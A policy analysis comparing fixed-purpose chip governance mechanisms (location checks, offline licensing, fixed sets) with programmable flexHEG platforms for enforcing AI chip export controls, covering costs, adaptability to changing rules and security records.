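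To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks. This is a strong result about relative cost, but it can't predict how many smuggled chips a real program would catch, because nobody knows how many there are. Feldgoise told Tavenner that investigators see only the smuggling they have already detected.

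The CSET researchers expect that chips found outside their declared locations would give leads to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. They also expect that smugglers would have to spend money to defeat the check. This could deter some of them, but Feldgoise said it is impossible to know how many. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, and that it use physical inspections only to follow up on suspicious results.

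IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a reliable location report would also let honest owners show that their chips had not gone to restricted buyers, which could make compliance easier.

### Offline licensing

An offline license lets a chip run for a set time or a set amount of work before the license must be renewed, much like a prepaid electricity meter. The chip never has to connect to the issuer.

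Two reports from January 2024 brought the idea into the debate on export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, examined it as a way to permit sales of chips that the controls would otherwise block. The other report, from CNAS, proposed a dedicated security module that would tie the chip's operation to a license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS compared the license key to the product keys that unlock paid software, and noted that some companies already use hardware licenses commercially.

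A basic version could work as follows:

1. At the factory, the maker gives the chip a unique ID, the issuer's public key and a protected counter.
2. The counter runs down as the chip is used.
3. Before it reaches zero, the owner requests a renewal and sends the issuer the chip's ID, along with a one-time number that the chip has generated.
4. If the issuer approves, it signs a message containing the ID, the one-time number and a new allowance.
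5. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, then refills its counter.
6. If no valid license arrives in time, the chip halts or drops to a low speed.

The ID prevents an owner from using one license on a thousand chips, and the one-time number stops them from loading the same license again every month.

#### Time or work

A license that expires after a set number of operations does not need a trustworthy clock, but its expiry date depends on how heavily the owner uses the chip. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so a license meant to cover 90 days at full speed would allow roughly 8 × 10²¹ operations. Real training jobs might reach 40% of full speed, and the same license would then last 225 days.

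The size of the allowance matters even if the meter is perfect. At 40% of full speed, 33,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is enough for a very large training run. An issuer that discovered the project in its second week could not stop it before the licenses ran out. Shorter licenses would reduce this delay, but they would need more frequent renewals, and a late renewal could stop an honest owner's machines.

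#### What a license does and does not prevent

A license limits how long a chip remains useful to anyone the issuer refuses to deal with. CNAS suggests refusing renewal when an owner is found to have bought chips in breach of an export agreement or won't take part in legally required verification. A stolen chip would work only until its allowance ran out.

The license doesn't record where the chip is or what it has been used for, so the issuer needs other evidence before deciding whether to renew it. Otherwise a smuggler could set up a front company in a permitted country, request licenses for chips the company supposedly owns, and send the licenses to wherever the chips really are. The chips would accept the licenses because every number would match. CNAS therefore says these mechanisms would need a way to track who owns each chip, and some form of inspection where tampering is a concern.

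Breaking a license check also gains an owner more than breaking a location check. A faked location has to be faked again every time a landmark checks it, while a chip with its license check disabled can run permanently without the issuer. The counter, the signature check and the circuit that halts the chip all have to resist someone with a laboratory and plenty of time. The issuer's private key needs equally good protection, since a thief could use it to sign licenses for every chip that trusts it.

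How much protection a mechanism needs depends on who owns the chip. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper evidence and occasional inspections might deter a company that would cheat only in secret, but an openly hostile owner can refuse to let the inspectors in.

### The fixed set

The RAND working paper also examined the fixed set, which is meant to keep chips bought for small jobs from becoming part of a supercomputer. In October 2023, the US Commerce Department had asked for technical ways to address this problem by stopping controlled chips from being combined in large numbers to train powerful models. The fixed set does not limit how long a chip runs or where it is.

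The seller first decides which chips belong together, perhaps the 256 chips in one order, and gives each a signed list of the others. When two chips connect, each must prove its identity to the other with its own secret key. If each is on the other's list, the link runs at full speed. Anything else the chip connects to, including the rest of the data center, gets only a slow link.

The mechanism limits training because chips working on the same model have to share their results constantly. Suppose two groups of chips train a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), each stored in two bytes. After every training step, each group has to send the other 200 gigabytes of updates. If a group's outside link carries one gigabyte a second, the exchange takes 200 seconds. Over 50,000 steps, the groups would spend nearly four months waiting for data. A buyer who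 only wants to load a finished model of that size has to wait 200 seconds only once.

A group of chips that has to work alone poses little threat. At 40% of full speed, 256 H100s would need about 31 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But each faster generation of chips loosens the limit unless the seller makes the groups smaller.

#### Where the limit could leak

The slow rate has to apply to the whole group. If each of the 256 chips could send one gigabyte a second, together they could move the 200 gigabytes in less than a second, and the limit would achieve almost nothing. A group limit of one gigabyte a second would keep each chip under about 4 megabytes a second. This is plenty for a text chatbot but would seriously hamper a customer who works with video.

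The restriction must also cover every route out of the chip. If a fixed set restricted only NVLink, the most obvious route, an H100 could still reach the wider network at 128 gigabytes a second.

Training methods can also get around it. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of processors that communicated 500 times less often than usual, with results as good as those from constant communication. In the example above, the same reduction would cut the waiting time from nearly four months to under six hours. How well such methods work for the largest models is harder to know, but a fixed set becomes less useful as they improve.

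Many other uses need little communication between groups. A company could run a separate copy of a finished model on each of a thousand groups and serve a thousand times as many customers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also spends much of its computation on attempts that groups can make independently. A fixed set therefore limits the size of one tightly connected training job, but not the total computing power that a buyer collects.

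Slower links have been tried commercially once, though without preset groups. US export rules issued in 2022 took into account how fast a chip could exchange data with others. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for China with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The US government dropped the test of link speed in October 2023. DeepSeek's work shows that skilled engineers can work around a moderate cut in link speed, but it is little evidence against a fixed set with a link hundreds of times slower.

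### Firmware or new silicon

Location verification is the easiest of the three to add to existing hardware, since recent chips can already sign messages. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, like Avellar and Grunewald, describes the change as a firmware update, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a demonstration on Nvidia's H100. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

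CNAS thought firmware could also provide an early version of offline licensing, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would have casings that reveal tampering, and eventually hardware that resists it.

The fixed-purpose mechanisms depend more on the chip's design. Firmware might be able to check a list of partners and slow a link down if the chip's designer gave it control over that link. But checking every partner's identity, protecting traffic at 900 gigabytes a second, and closing all the other routes require dedicated circuits.

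| Mechanism | What firmware could add to existing chips | What needs new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signed replies to timed challenges | Better protection for the key, faster signing |
| Offline licensing | A basic counter and license check | A counter, clock and off-switch that resist physical attack |
| Fixed set | Possibly a partner list and slower links | Protected links at full speed, limits on every route |

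Owners can decline to install new firmware, a practical drawback that the table leaves out. For location verification, this is tolerable as long as the registry lists the chip, because the chip's failure to respond will be noticeable. A license or a fixed set has no effect on a chip whose owner never installs it, so firmware versions of these two would mainly have to be installed before export, with rollback protection.

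Firmware is also easier to defeat than purpose-built hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, concedes this in *The Chip Security Act* but argues that tamper-proof hardware would probably need much more research. FAI thinks delay checks would still strongly deter large projects in the meantime, because a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is weaker if one firmware flaw lets a smuggler compromise every chip of the same model, since faking each additional chip's location would then take very little effort.

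### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, TechInformed summarized a Reuters report that Nvidia had built software to estimate which country a chip was running in. Customers would install an agent, a small program on the server, and Nvidia would combine data from the chip with the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the software as an optional tool for managing large numbers of chips, for example by catching power spikes and overheating.

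Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is now generally available and free to owners of the company's data-center chips. Nvidia has published the source code of its software agent so that customers can see what it collects. The agent can read data from a machine but can't change its settings, so it can't stop a chip. The service can show customers their chips by site and run Nvidia's attestation check daily or on request.

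On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (younger cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. These customers would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Voltgrid News noted that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses.

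Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia had shipped roughly 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so the tool covers only about 1% of them. The new requirement will raise that share, but smugglers who buy through shell companies are unlikely to enroll their chips voluntarily.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations Under Export* (2026) reports that Nvidia's tool uses communication delay to judge whether chips are at authorized sites. How hard the tool is to fool depends on which component answers the timed challenge. A smuggler would have to extract the chip's key if the chip signs each reply itself, but would only have to tamper with software on their own server if the tool's software agent answers. Nvidia's technical description of the service doesn't explain how it measures location. Older Hopper chips, including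 the H100, can appear in the inventory without attestation.

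## What does programmability gain when goals or agreements change?

The main argument for a programmable platform is that hardware changes slowly. If a government wants a new kind of check and the chips in use can't perform it, manufacturers have to design new chips, which then have to replace the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a feature to all the leading designs might take 1 to 4 years. Once the new chips are on sale, the previous generation would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin work.

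The turnover figure is better supported than the design figure because it comes from Epoch AI's data on how much computing power each generation of Nvidia chips has contributed over time. But it depends on growth, because old chips stop mattering when newer ones supply far more computing power. If an electricity shortage slowed data center construction, the old chips would matter for longer. The design figure is a rough guess, since Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering schedules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that building flexHEG-style security into the chips themselves would take perhaps 3 to 5 years.

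A new rule could reach chips that already carry a platform much sooner. Petrie and colleagues suggest a three-month update deadline, so every working chip would have the new rule within three months of the rule's release. Aarne and Petrie would start with a deadline of about one month, so that developers can fix early bugs quickly, then lengthen it as the firmware becomes stable. They would shorten it again if AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

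The 3.7 to 7.9 years is roughly 15 to 30 times as long as the three months. Both times are measured from when the rule is finished, so they exclude the time needed to write it and get it agreed.

### A new objective two years after deployment

Suppose chips with a governance mechanism have been on sale for two years when governments decide to control something nobody had planned for. Assume, for illustration, that writing and testing the new rule takes six months and negotiating it takes another six. The table shows how long the new objective would stay uncovered.

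| What the chips already have | What has to happen | Time uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed function with a signed setting, where a new value is enough | Agree the value, wait for renewals | Up to 9 months |
| A platform that can measure what the rule needs | Write the rule, agree it, wait for renewals | Up to 15 months |
| A function fixed in silicon that does a different job | Write the requirement, agree it, replace the chips | 4.7 to 8.9 years |
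| A platform that cannot measure what the rule needs | Write the requirement, agree it, replace the chips | 4.7 to 8.9 years |

A location check delivered as firmware doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. Its maker might be able to install a different function within months, if the existing hardware could perform it and owners accepted the update. The platform therefore has a bigger advantage over functions built into silicon than over firmware. Its advantage over firmware is that its designers gave it access to workload data and control over the chip in advance.

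The 15-month figure is also a little optimistic. If the first platform chips went on sale only two years before the new objective appeared, some frontier work would still run on older chips without the platform. On the slower turnover estimate, those chips would remain useful for another 23 months, and they could not receive the update.

Slow negotiations matter more. If the talks took three years instead of six months, the platform would leave the objective uncovered for up to 3 years and 9 months. A chip maker that started a redesign on the first day of the talks could, in the best case, replace the old chips by about the same date. In the worst case, it would need more than four years longer. It would also risk designing for the wrong requirements, because the agreement would not yet be settled.

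Petrie and colleagues argue that widespread flexHEGs would let states respond to new problems without negotiating a new treaty for each one. That is plausible if the original treaty gives an agreed group the power to make rules, but the group's members still have to agree. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, the approvers are major states or blocs, and all of them must sign each change. Aarne and Petrie accept that a larger group will take longer to decide. They also expect each new restriction to wait until the most risk-tolerant member thinks the danger justifies it.

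Deadlock could also shut down all the chips when the current rules expire. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend those rules. The chips would keep running, but the rules would not cover the new objective until the talks succeeded. If one approver could grant an extension alone, it might publicly sign the new rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centers.

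All of these platform figures assume that a chip stops, or falls back to a restricted mode, when its owner doesn't update. Without that consequence, owners would tend to install looser rules and skip stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet and see some appeal in it, since owners would never have to fear an abusive update. A ratchet would suit a system that starts strict and relaxes as evidence comes in, but it would be a poor way to respond to a newly discovered danger.

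### The AI Diffusion Framework

American export policy has changed direction often enough to test these claims against real events. In January 2025, the Biden administration's BIS issued the AI Diffusion Framework. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and it added controls on the weights (learned parameters) of certain AI models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

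A location check could have helped enforce the country tiers. If the government had moved a country to another tier, the verifier would have needed a new list of permitted places, but the chip wouldn't have had to change. Petrie and colleagues describe controls on weights, due to start in 2026, for certain data centers that ran controlled models in "tier 2" countries. Operators would have had to keep the weights behind a narrow interface, so that even a rogue employee with physical access couldn't steal them. A location check wouldn't have prevented that theft, but a programmable platform might have helped, because it could encrypt a model so that only approved chips could run it.

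BIS dropped the requirement to protect weights four months after introducing it, and never enforced it. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, a manufacturer that began designing a special circuit for the requirement in January 2025 would have finished between January 2026 and January 2029. On a programmable platform, the same reversal would have wasted one policy module. The link-speed test that led Nvidia to design the H800 had been similarly short-lived.

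The reversal also weakened the case for platforms. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had recommended using export rules such as the Diffusion Framework to create demand for flexHEG-style hardware. The US government dropped the framework a month later. A platform can adapt to changing policy once it exists, but companies are unlikely to spend years building one unless some policy stays in place long enough to make the work profitable.

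BIS did not formally rescind the framework until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime it was unclear which provisions still applied. People can tolerate an unenforced law, but chips whose rules expired every three months unless renewed would have required the signers to decide about six times in those 18 months whether to keep the rule running.

### The rule on remote access

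The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which rescinded the framework, also introduced an objective that chip tracking can't serve. It took effect on November 19. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

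The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Data centers networked to work as a unified whole count together. The rule also requires a data center that bought its chips for permitted customers to get a license if it later starts serving restricted ones above the threshold.

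A location check can't detect any of this, because the chip never moves. A fixed set is no better, because one customer could exceed the threshold by renting three groups of 256 H100s.

A programmable platform could implement part of the rule. A policy module might add up the computing power that each customer account uses across linked data centers and sign the total. It might also help apply BIS's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, if their computation looks different enough from language model training. But the rule depends on who ultimately owns the customer, and Petrie and colleagues list the real beneficiary of a computation among the facts that a flexHEG cannot verify. If a Chinese company rented chips through a shell company in Singapore, the guarantee processor would have only the account details that the data center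 supplied.

Offline licensing could have adapted to the change most directly, although it is a fixed-purpose mechanism. If investigators found that a data center was serving restricted customers without permission, the issuer could refuse to renew the licenses for the data center's chips. The chips would not need to change, because the issuer decides using evidence from outside them. Much of that evidence would come from the ownership checks on customers that the new rule already requires of data centers and chip exporters. The rule gives existing providers 90 days to get permission, which happens to be about one license renewal period.

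A location check does suit another part of the document. BIS now requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. A verifier could apply this rule by updating its list of permitted places. But the exemption for companies with American headquarters again depends on ownership, which the verifier would have to look up in a registry.

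Changing the law was the slow step in this case. BIS had taken the position in 2009, and repeated it in 2014, that its export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The first of the modern controls on AI chips came in October 2022, and the rule that closed the gap followed just over four years later. A quick hardware redesign would have taken about as long. A programmable platform installed in 2022 would have had no such rule to enforce until then.

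### What a new rule can detect

Petrie and colleagues say a flexHEG can separate acceptable from unacceptable uses only where the computations themselves differ technically. A difference in ownership or intent alone doesn't meet that condition. To tell military from civilian work, or attack from defense, they would rely on inspections, whistleblowers, financial intelligence and ordinary spying. A new policy module can't supply this information, even if it can be deployed quickly.

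The guarantee processor also has little information about where incoming data came from or what people do with results after they leave the platform.

Within that boundary, a rule can use only what the hardware measures. For example, if a later agreement covered traffic between chips in the same rack, an update could not give a guarantee processor on the network card a direct view of it. An update also could not let a device that measures only electricity use identify the data in a training run. The designers of a platform therefore have to guess which measurements future rules will need, and if they guess wrong, the wait is the same 3.7 to 7.9 years.

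Some parts of a platform might also be permanent on purpose. Petrie and colleagues discuss a baseline ruleset that would always allow certain uses, such as working on small clusters or running approved models, even if the owner's license had expired. This would protect owners from losing all use of their chips in a dispute, but it would be hard to force anyone to update the baseline, so a loophole in it could last as long as the chips. Permanently approving a model is similarly risky, because people may not discover how it can be misused until long after its release.

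### Rules that go out of date

AI methods change even if the objective stays the same. The EU AI Act, for example, treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a systemic risk. Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, while the Act's threshold has stayed fixed. At that rate, training computation grows tenfold in about 20 months. Methods are also becoming more efficient, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. A regulator might therefore want to raise the threshold to avoid catching ordinary models, or lower it to keep catching dangerous ones.

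Changing a numerical limit doesn't require a programmable platform, because a fixed counter that reads its limit from a signed file can accept a new number just as quickly. Choosing the number is harder. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it. Guided by broad tests of ability, the panel would change the limit when a model matched earlier performance with less computation. They add that these tests are still imprecise, so the limit would need a large safety margin.

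Programmability is more useful when developers change how they build models, because the rule may then count the wrong quantity. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a large "teacher" model and uses its output to train a smaller one. Ansari describes a loophole in which the teacher exceeds the limit but is never released, while the smaller model stays below the limit and is sold. A simple counter that resets for each training run would not link the two models. The flexHEG counting procedure could link them, as long as the teacher's output reached the smaller model with its record of past computation attached.

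Developers can also make a model more capable by having it do more computation when it answers a question, and a limit on training doesn't cover that computation. A new module could in principle count it. But Ansari found almost no research on how to govern computation at this stage, so even if a platform were in use today, there would be no tested rule to install on it.

Distributed training is a problem for both kinds of mechanism. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected by ordinary internet. The machines training one such model, INTELLECT-1, had to synchronize only once every 38 minutes. The makers of a fixed set with an adjustable link speed could respond by lowering the speed, but this would increasingly harm honest customers. A platform could switch from relying on link speed to counting total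 computation, but only on chips that carry the platform.

Petrie and colleagues concede that adapting the checks to each change in the technology could be expensive and slow, and hope that AI programming tools will bring the cost down.

### The platform has to come first

A programmable platform has no effect until somebody builds and installs it. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies were planning enormous data centers for 2025 to 2030 and might still be using them for AI development after that. Additions to existing chips, or new firmware and software, could arrive sooner than integrated hardware but would be less secure. If chip makers began work on the integrated version in December 2026, the changeover would end between mid-2030 and late 2034, based on the estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

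The changeover may come too late. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, governments' leverage over chip manufacturing erodes by about 2032, while in the optimistic one it lasts until about 2036. These dates are rough, but most of the range for the changeover falls after 2032.

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, also rates the readiness of 20 of the mechanisms on a four-step scale. Those rated "currently deployable" have working versions, "near-term" ones need only engineering work, those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Ansari then asks which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, agreements between two states, multilateral treaties and voluntary action by industry. The table gives the ratings most relevant to platforms and fixed-purpose mechanisms, with physical inspection for comparison.

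| Mechanism | Readiness | Central to a multilateral treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Yes |
| Location check in software | Near-term | No, better suited to two-state agreements |
| Counting computation on the chip | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Verification by flexHEG | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Off-switch built into the chip | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Limits on links between chips, built into the chip | Speculative | No |
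| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | Speculative | Yes |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties most need are also the least mature, and estimates that the most important ones are at least 6 to 8 years away. Physical inspection is an exception, and Ansari rates coarse monitoring of electricity use as both deployable and useful to a treaty. Neither can check in detail what a chip has computed. Like a location check, the link limits have only one job, but they rank below flexHEG for readiness, so a narrow purpose doesn't by itself make a mechanism easy to build.

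One researcher assigned the ratings from published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Chip makers may have more advanced designs that they haven't published. At least one rating looks dated, because Nvidia's location software is now in commercial use. No flexHEG has been deployed in a comparable way. Ansari advises governments to fund the missing research, and not to pass laws that assume the results are already available.

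## Is a programmable platform harder to secure?

A location check only has to receive a number, sign it and send it back. A guarantee processor has to run rules written after it was manufactured, so its designers give it a general-purpose processor, wide access to the AI chip's data and a way to receive new code. An attacker can try to exploit each of these. But new code can also fix flaws in the platform's software, whereas a flaw in silicon lasts as long as the chip.

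### What generality adds to the attack surface

A system's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could try to interfere with it, and every additional line of code enlarges that set. Suppose, for illustration, that one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines survives testing. A 5,000-line location check would then have about a 39% chance of containing at least one such flaw, while a 100,000-line rule checker would contain about ten.

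Some of a platform's code also has to read input from the party being inspected. In the declaration method, the developer describes each operation to the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne consider letting developers write these descriptions in a general-purpose language such as C, but warn that the security implications need careful thought. A fixed library of permitted operations would give attackers less to exploit. They also discuss adapting PyTorch, which many developers use to train models, and note that it was not designed for security.

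A compromised platform can also do more damage than a compromised fixed-purpose mechanism. Someone who takes over a location check can lie about where the chip is, while someone who takes over a guarantee processor might be able to copy a company's model from memory or stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne also describe subtler sabotage, in which a state introduces small, unpredictable errors into a rival's calculations to slow its AI development.

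Anyone who can sign an update can change what every device does, so a thief who stole the signing keys could too. If several parties must sign each update, the thief would have to steal several keys. The key that signs licenses is a similar weakness, and Petrie (2025) warns in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that destroying every copy of it would permanently disable the chips. One suggested defense against theft is to use a different key for each batch of chips. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would expose 5% of the chips. Stealing a license key would still do less damage than stealing the update keys, because it removes one restriction, while the update keys let the thief install anything the hardware can run.

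Software flaws also take little effort to exploit at scale. An attacker who has to open casings spends time and equipment on each chip and ruins hardware in the process, whereas an attacker with a software flaw may be able to use it on every chip of the same model. Ansari argues that designers should say which class of adversary a mechanism can withstand instead of treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no label. For some adversaries, the realistic targets are mostly logical, such as weak secure boot, mistakes in license checks, or classifiers that a reworked job can evade. Fixed-purpose mechanisms can have the first two problems, but they rarely need a classifier.

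A simple function is also easy to duplicate. Petrie's off-switch repeats the same license check in thousands of blocks, each controlling a small but essential operation. An attacker, who usually needs only one success, would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A designer can't put thousands of guarantee processors on a chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three from different manufacturers and having them vote, which would protect against one bad processor but not against a mistake in the rule that all three run.

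*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about security features on the AI chip itself. It predicts that these features will likely have irreparable flaws, "especially for complex or dynamic mechanisms", without a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips. One reason is that a company that tightens the security of an AI chip may have to delay the whole product. The paper instead recommends separate hardware that only does verification. A guarantee processor on its own card partly meets this objection, but one built as new firmware on the AI chip's existing cores does not.

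### How powerful the guarantee processor has to be

Auditors want a processor small and simple enough to understand completely. Petrie and Aarne agree, and give this as a reason to have a dedicated processor. But they would also like it to be able to recheck the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 compute units, which takes a lot of computing power.

A Blackwell B200 can perform about 2.25 quadrillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne want would perform one 192nd of that, or nearly 12 trillion. The main core of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, runs at about 100 million cycles a second, so the guarantee processor would be more than 100,000 times faster.

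How much of that speed is needed depends on how soon the verifier must catch a false declaration. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an AI chip processes ten kernels, or blocks of work, per second. If a guarantee processor rechecked whole kernels chosen at random, its speed would determine how often it could finish one.

| Speed of the guarantee processor | Time to recheck one kernel |
|---|---|
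| One 192nd of the AI chip | 19 seconds |
| A hundred times slower | 32 minutes |
| About the speed of OpenTitan's core | Nearly 4 weeks |

A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks, so if a developer misdescribed most of the work, even the processor in the middle row would detect this within about an hour of the start. It would probably miss a ten-minute job on a handful of chips. Petrie and Aarne accept that a less powerful processor than they ask for could work, and this arithmetic suggests that a much less powerful one could be enough if the rule concerns only very large runs. A rule meant to stop brief misuse of a finished model needs the faster processor, which is harder to audit.

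Security depends on the type of circuit as well as the amount. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some of the checks on FPGAs, chips whose logic the owner can configure after manufacture. An FPGA consists largely of repeated blocks, so an inspector with a microscope may more easily notice one that doesn't belong.

### The record of comparable systems

Intel's Management Engine is probably the commercial product most similar to a guarantee processor. It is a small computer inside Intel's chipsets that runs separately from the main processor, has privileged access to the machine and accepts signed firmware updates. Petrie and Aarne mention it as a related design, though a closed and obfuscated one.

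In May 2017, Intel disclosed a flaw in remote-management software on the engine that could let an attacker take control without a valid password. The flaw had been in its products for about seven years. Later that year, after outside researchers reported problems, Intel reviewed the engine and announced several more flaws, some of which could let unauthorized code run on it. In 2020, the security company Positive Technologies reported an error in the engine's permanent boot code, which a firmware update can't correct. The error affected most Intel chipsets from the previous five years.

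This is good evidence that a privileged, updatable processor can have serious flaws that go unnoticed for years. It is weaker evidence about flexHEG, whose designers want outsiders to be able to read all of the code. The history also counts against fixed logic, because Intel could patch the 2017 flaws but not the 2020 flaw, which was in the part that nobody could change.

Confidential computing, the commercial use of trusted execution environments to protect data in the cloud, has instead been vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, academic teams published three of them, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacks defeated protections on server processors from Intel or AMD with equipment that cost about $1,000 or less, and about $50 in one case. TEE.fail obtained keys that sign attestations and showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential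 computing as well, so that a machine would appear protected when it wasn't. Intel and AMD responded that they don't claim their products are secure against attackers with physical access.

The researchers had exploited a known gap. Ansari cites the RAND working paper's warning that existing GPU security features, which chip makers designed for cloud customers who share machines, don't protect the GPU from physical attack. In chip governance, the inspected party has the chip in its own building. That is also true when the chip uses a fixed-purpose mechanism, and a location check fails if its signing key leaks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key. The 2025 attacks are therefore a reason to put either kind of mechanism in a secure enclosure.

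Good enclosures exist for smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate what it would cost per chip.

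### Small, open and proven designs

Aarne and Petrie expect commercial security parts to fall short of what rival states would need, because chip companies rush to release products and buyers can't easily judge security. They have more hope for the open-source projects OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4. OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust, small components that hold keys and check firmware before a machine starts. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which keeps programs from interfering with each other.

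| Project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | 32 kilobytes of permanent boot code | Announced in 2019, production began in 2025 |
| Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | 48 kilobytes of permanent boot code in its first version | Announced in 2022, version 1.0 in 2024 |
| seL4 | About 8,700 lines of C | About 20 person-years for the original proof, including tools |

Petrie and colleagues recommend extending OpenTitan or Caliptra into a guarantee processor. They also want companies to publish the designs of existing modules, such as the processor that manages Nvidia's GPUs. An extension would start from code that many outsiders have studied. But OpenTitan and Caliptra are small because they don't have to analyze what a computer is calculating, and the code for evaluating a training run would be new.

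The seL4 project shows how much certainty is possible. In 2009, its team completed a computer-checked mathematical proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. In the process, the team found more than a hundred defects that testing had missed. The work took 20 person-years, about 11 for the proof itself and the rest for reusable tools. The proof assumes the hardware works correctly, so it gives no protection against tampering with the chip.

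Proving a whole platform correct would take much more work. At the rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a 100,000-line rule checker would take about 126 person-years, assuming effort grows only in proportion to size. Petrie and Aarne allow 10 to 40 person-years for designing the guarantee processor. A platform's developers would also have to prove each new policy module correct, or prove that the base can contain the damage from a bad one, whereas a license counter would need to be proved correct only once.

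Even a complete proof doesn't show that the specification is right. For example, a team could prove that the flexHEG counting procedure works exactly as Petrie and Aarne describe it, but the procedure would still miss computation that never leads to a message.

### When nobody can patch the logic

Defenders of platforms can reply that people make mistakes in fixed circuits too, and cannot correct them later. Petrie's off-switch is a useful test because it is so simple. Its blocks check licenses with ECDSA, a widely used signature method. No owner can alter the built-in public keys, and the chip contains no secret to extract. But if someone finds a way to forge ECDSA signatures, no update can switch the blocks to another method.

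That risk became more concrete in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that the internet relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics, so every correct implementation of the affected methods has them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

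The companies haven't named the affected methods, so outsiders don't know whether ECDSA is one of them. They also won't publish how they found the weaknesses, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. But ECDSA is not a post-quantum method, so the US government's call to switch applies to it either way. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching within about seven months. The owner of chips with an ECDSA-only off-switch would need at least six times as long, based on the earlier estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years to design and spread new hardware.

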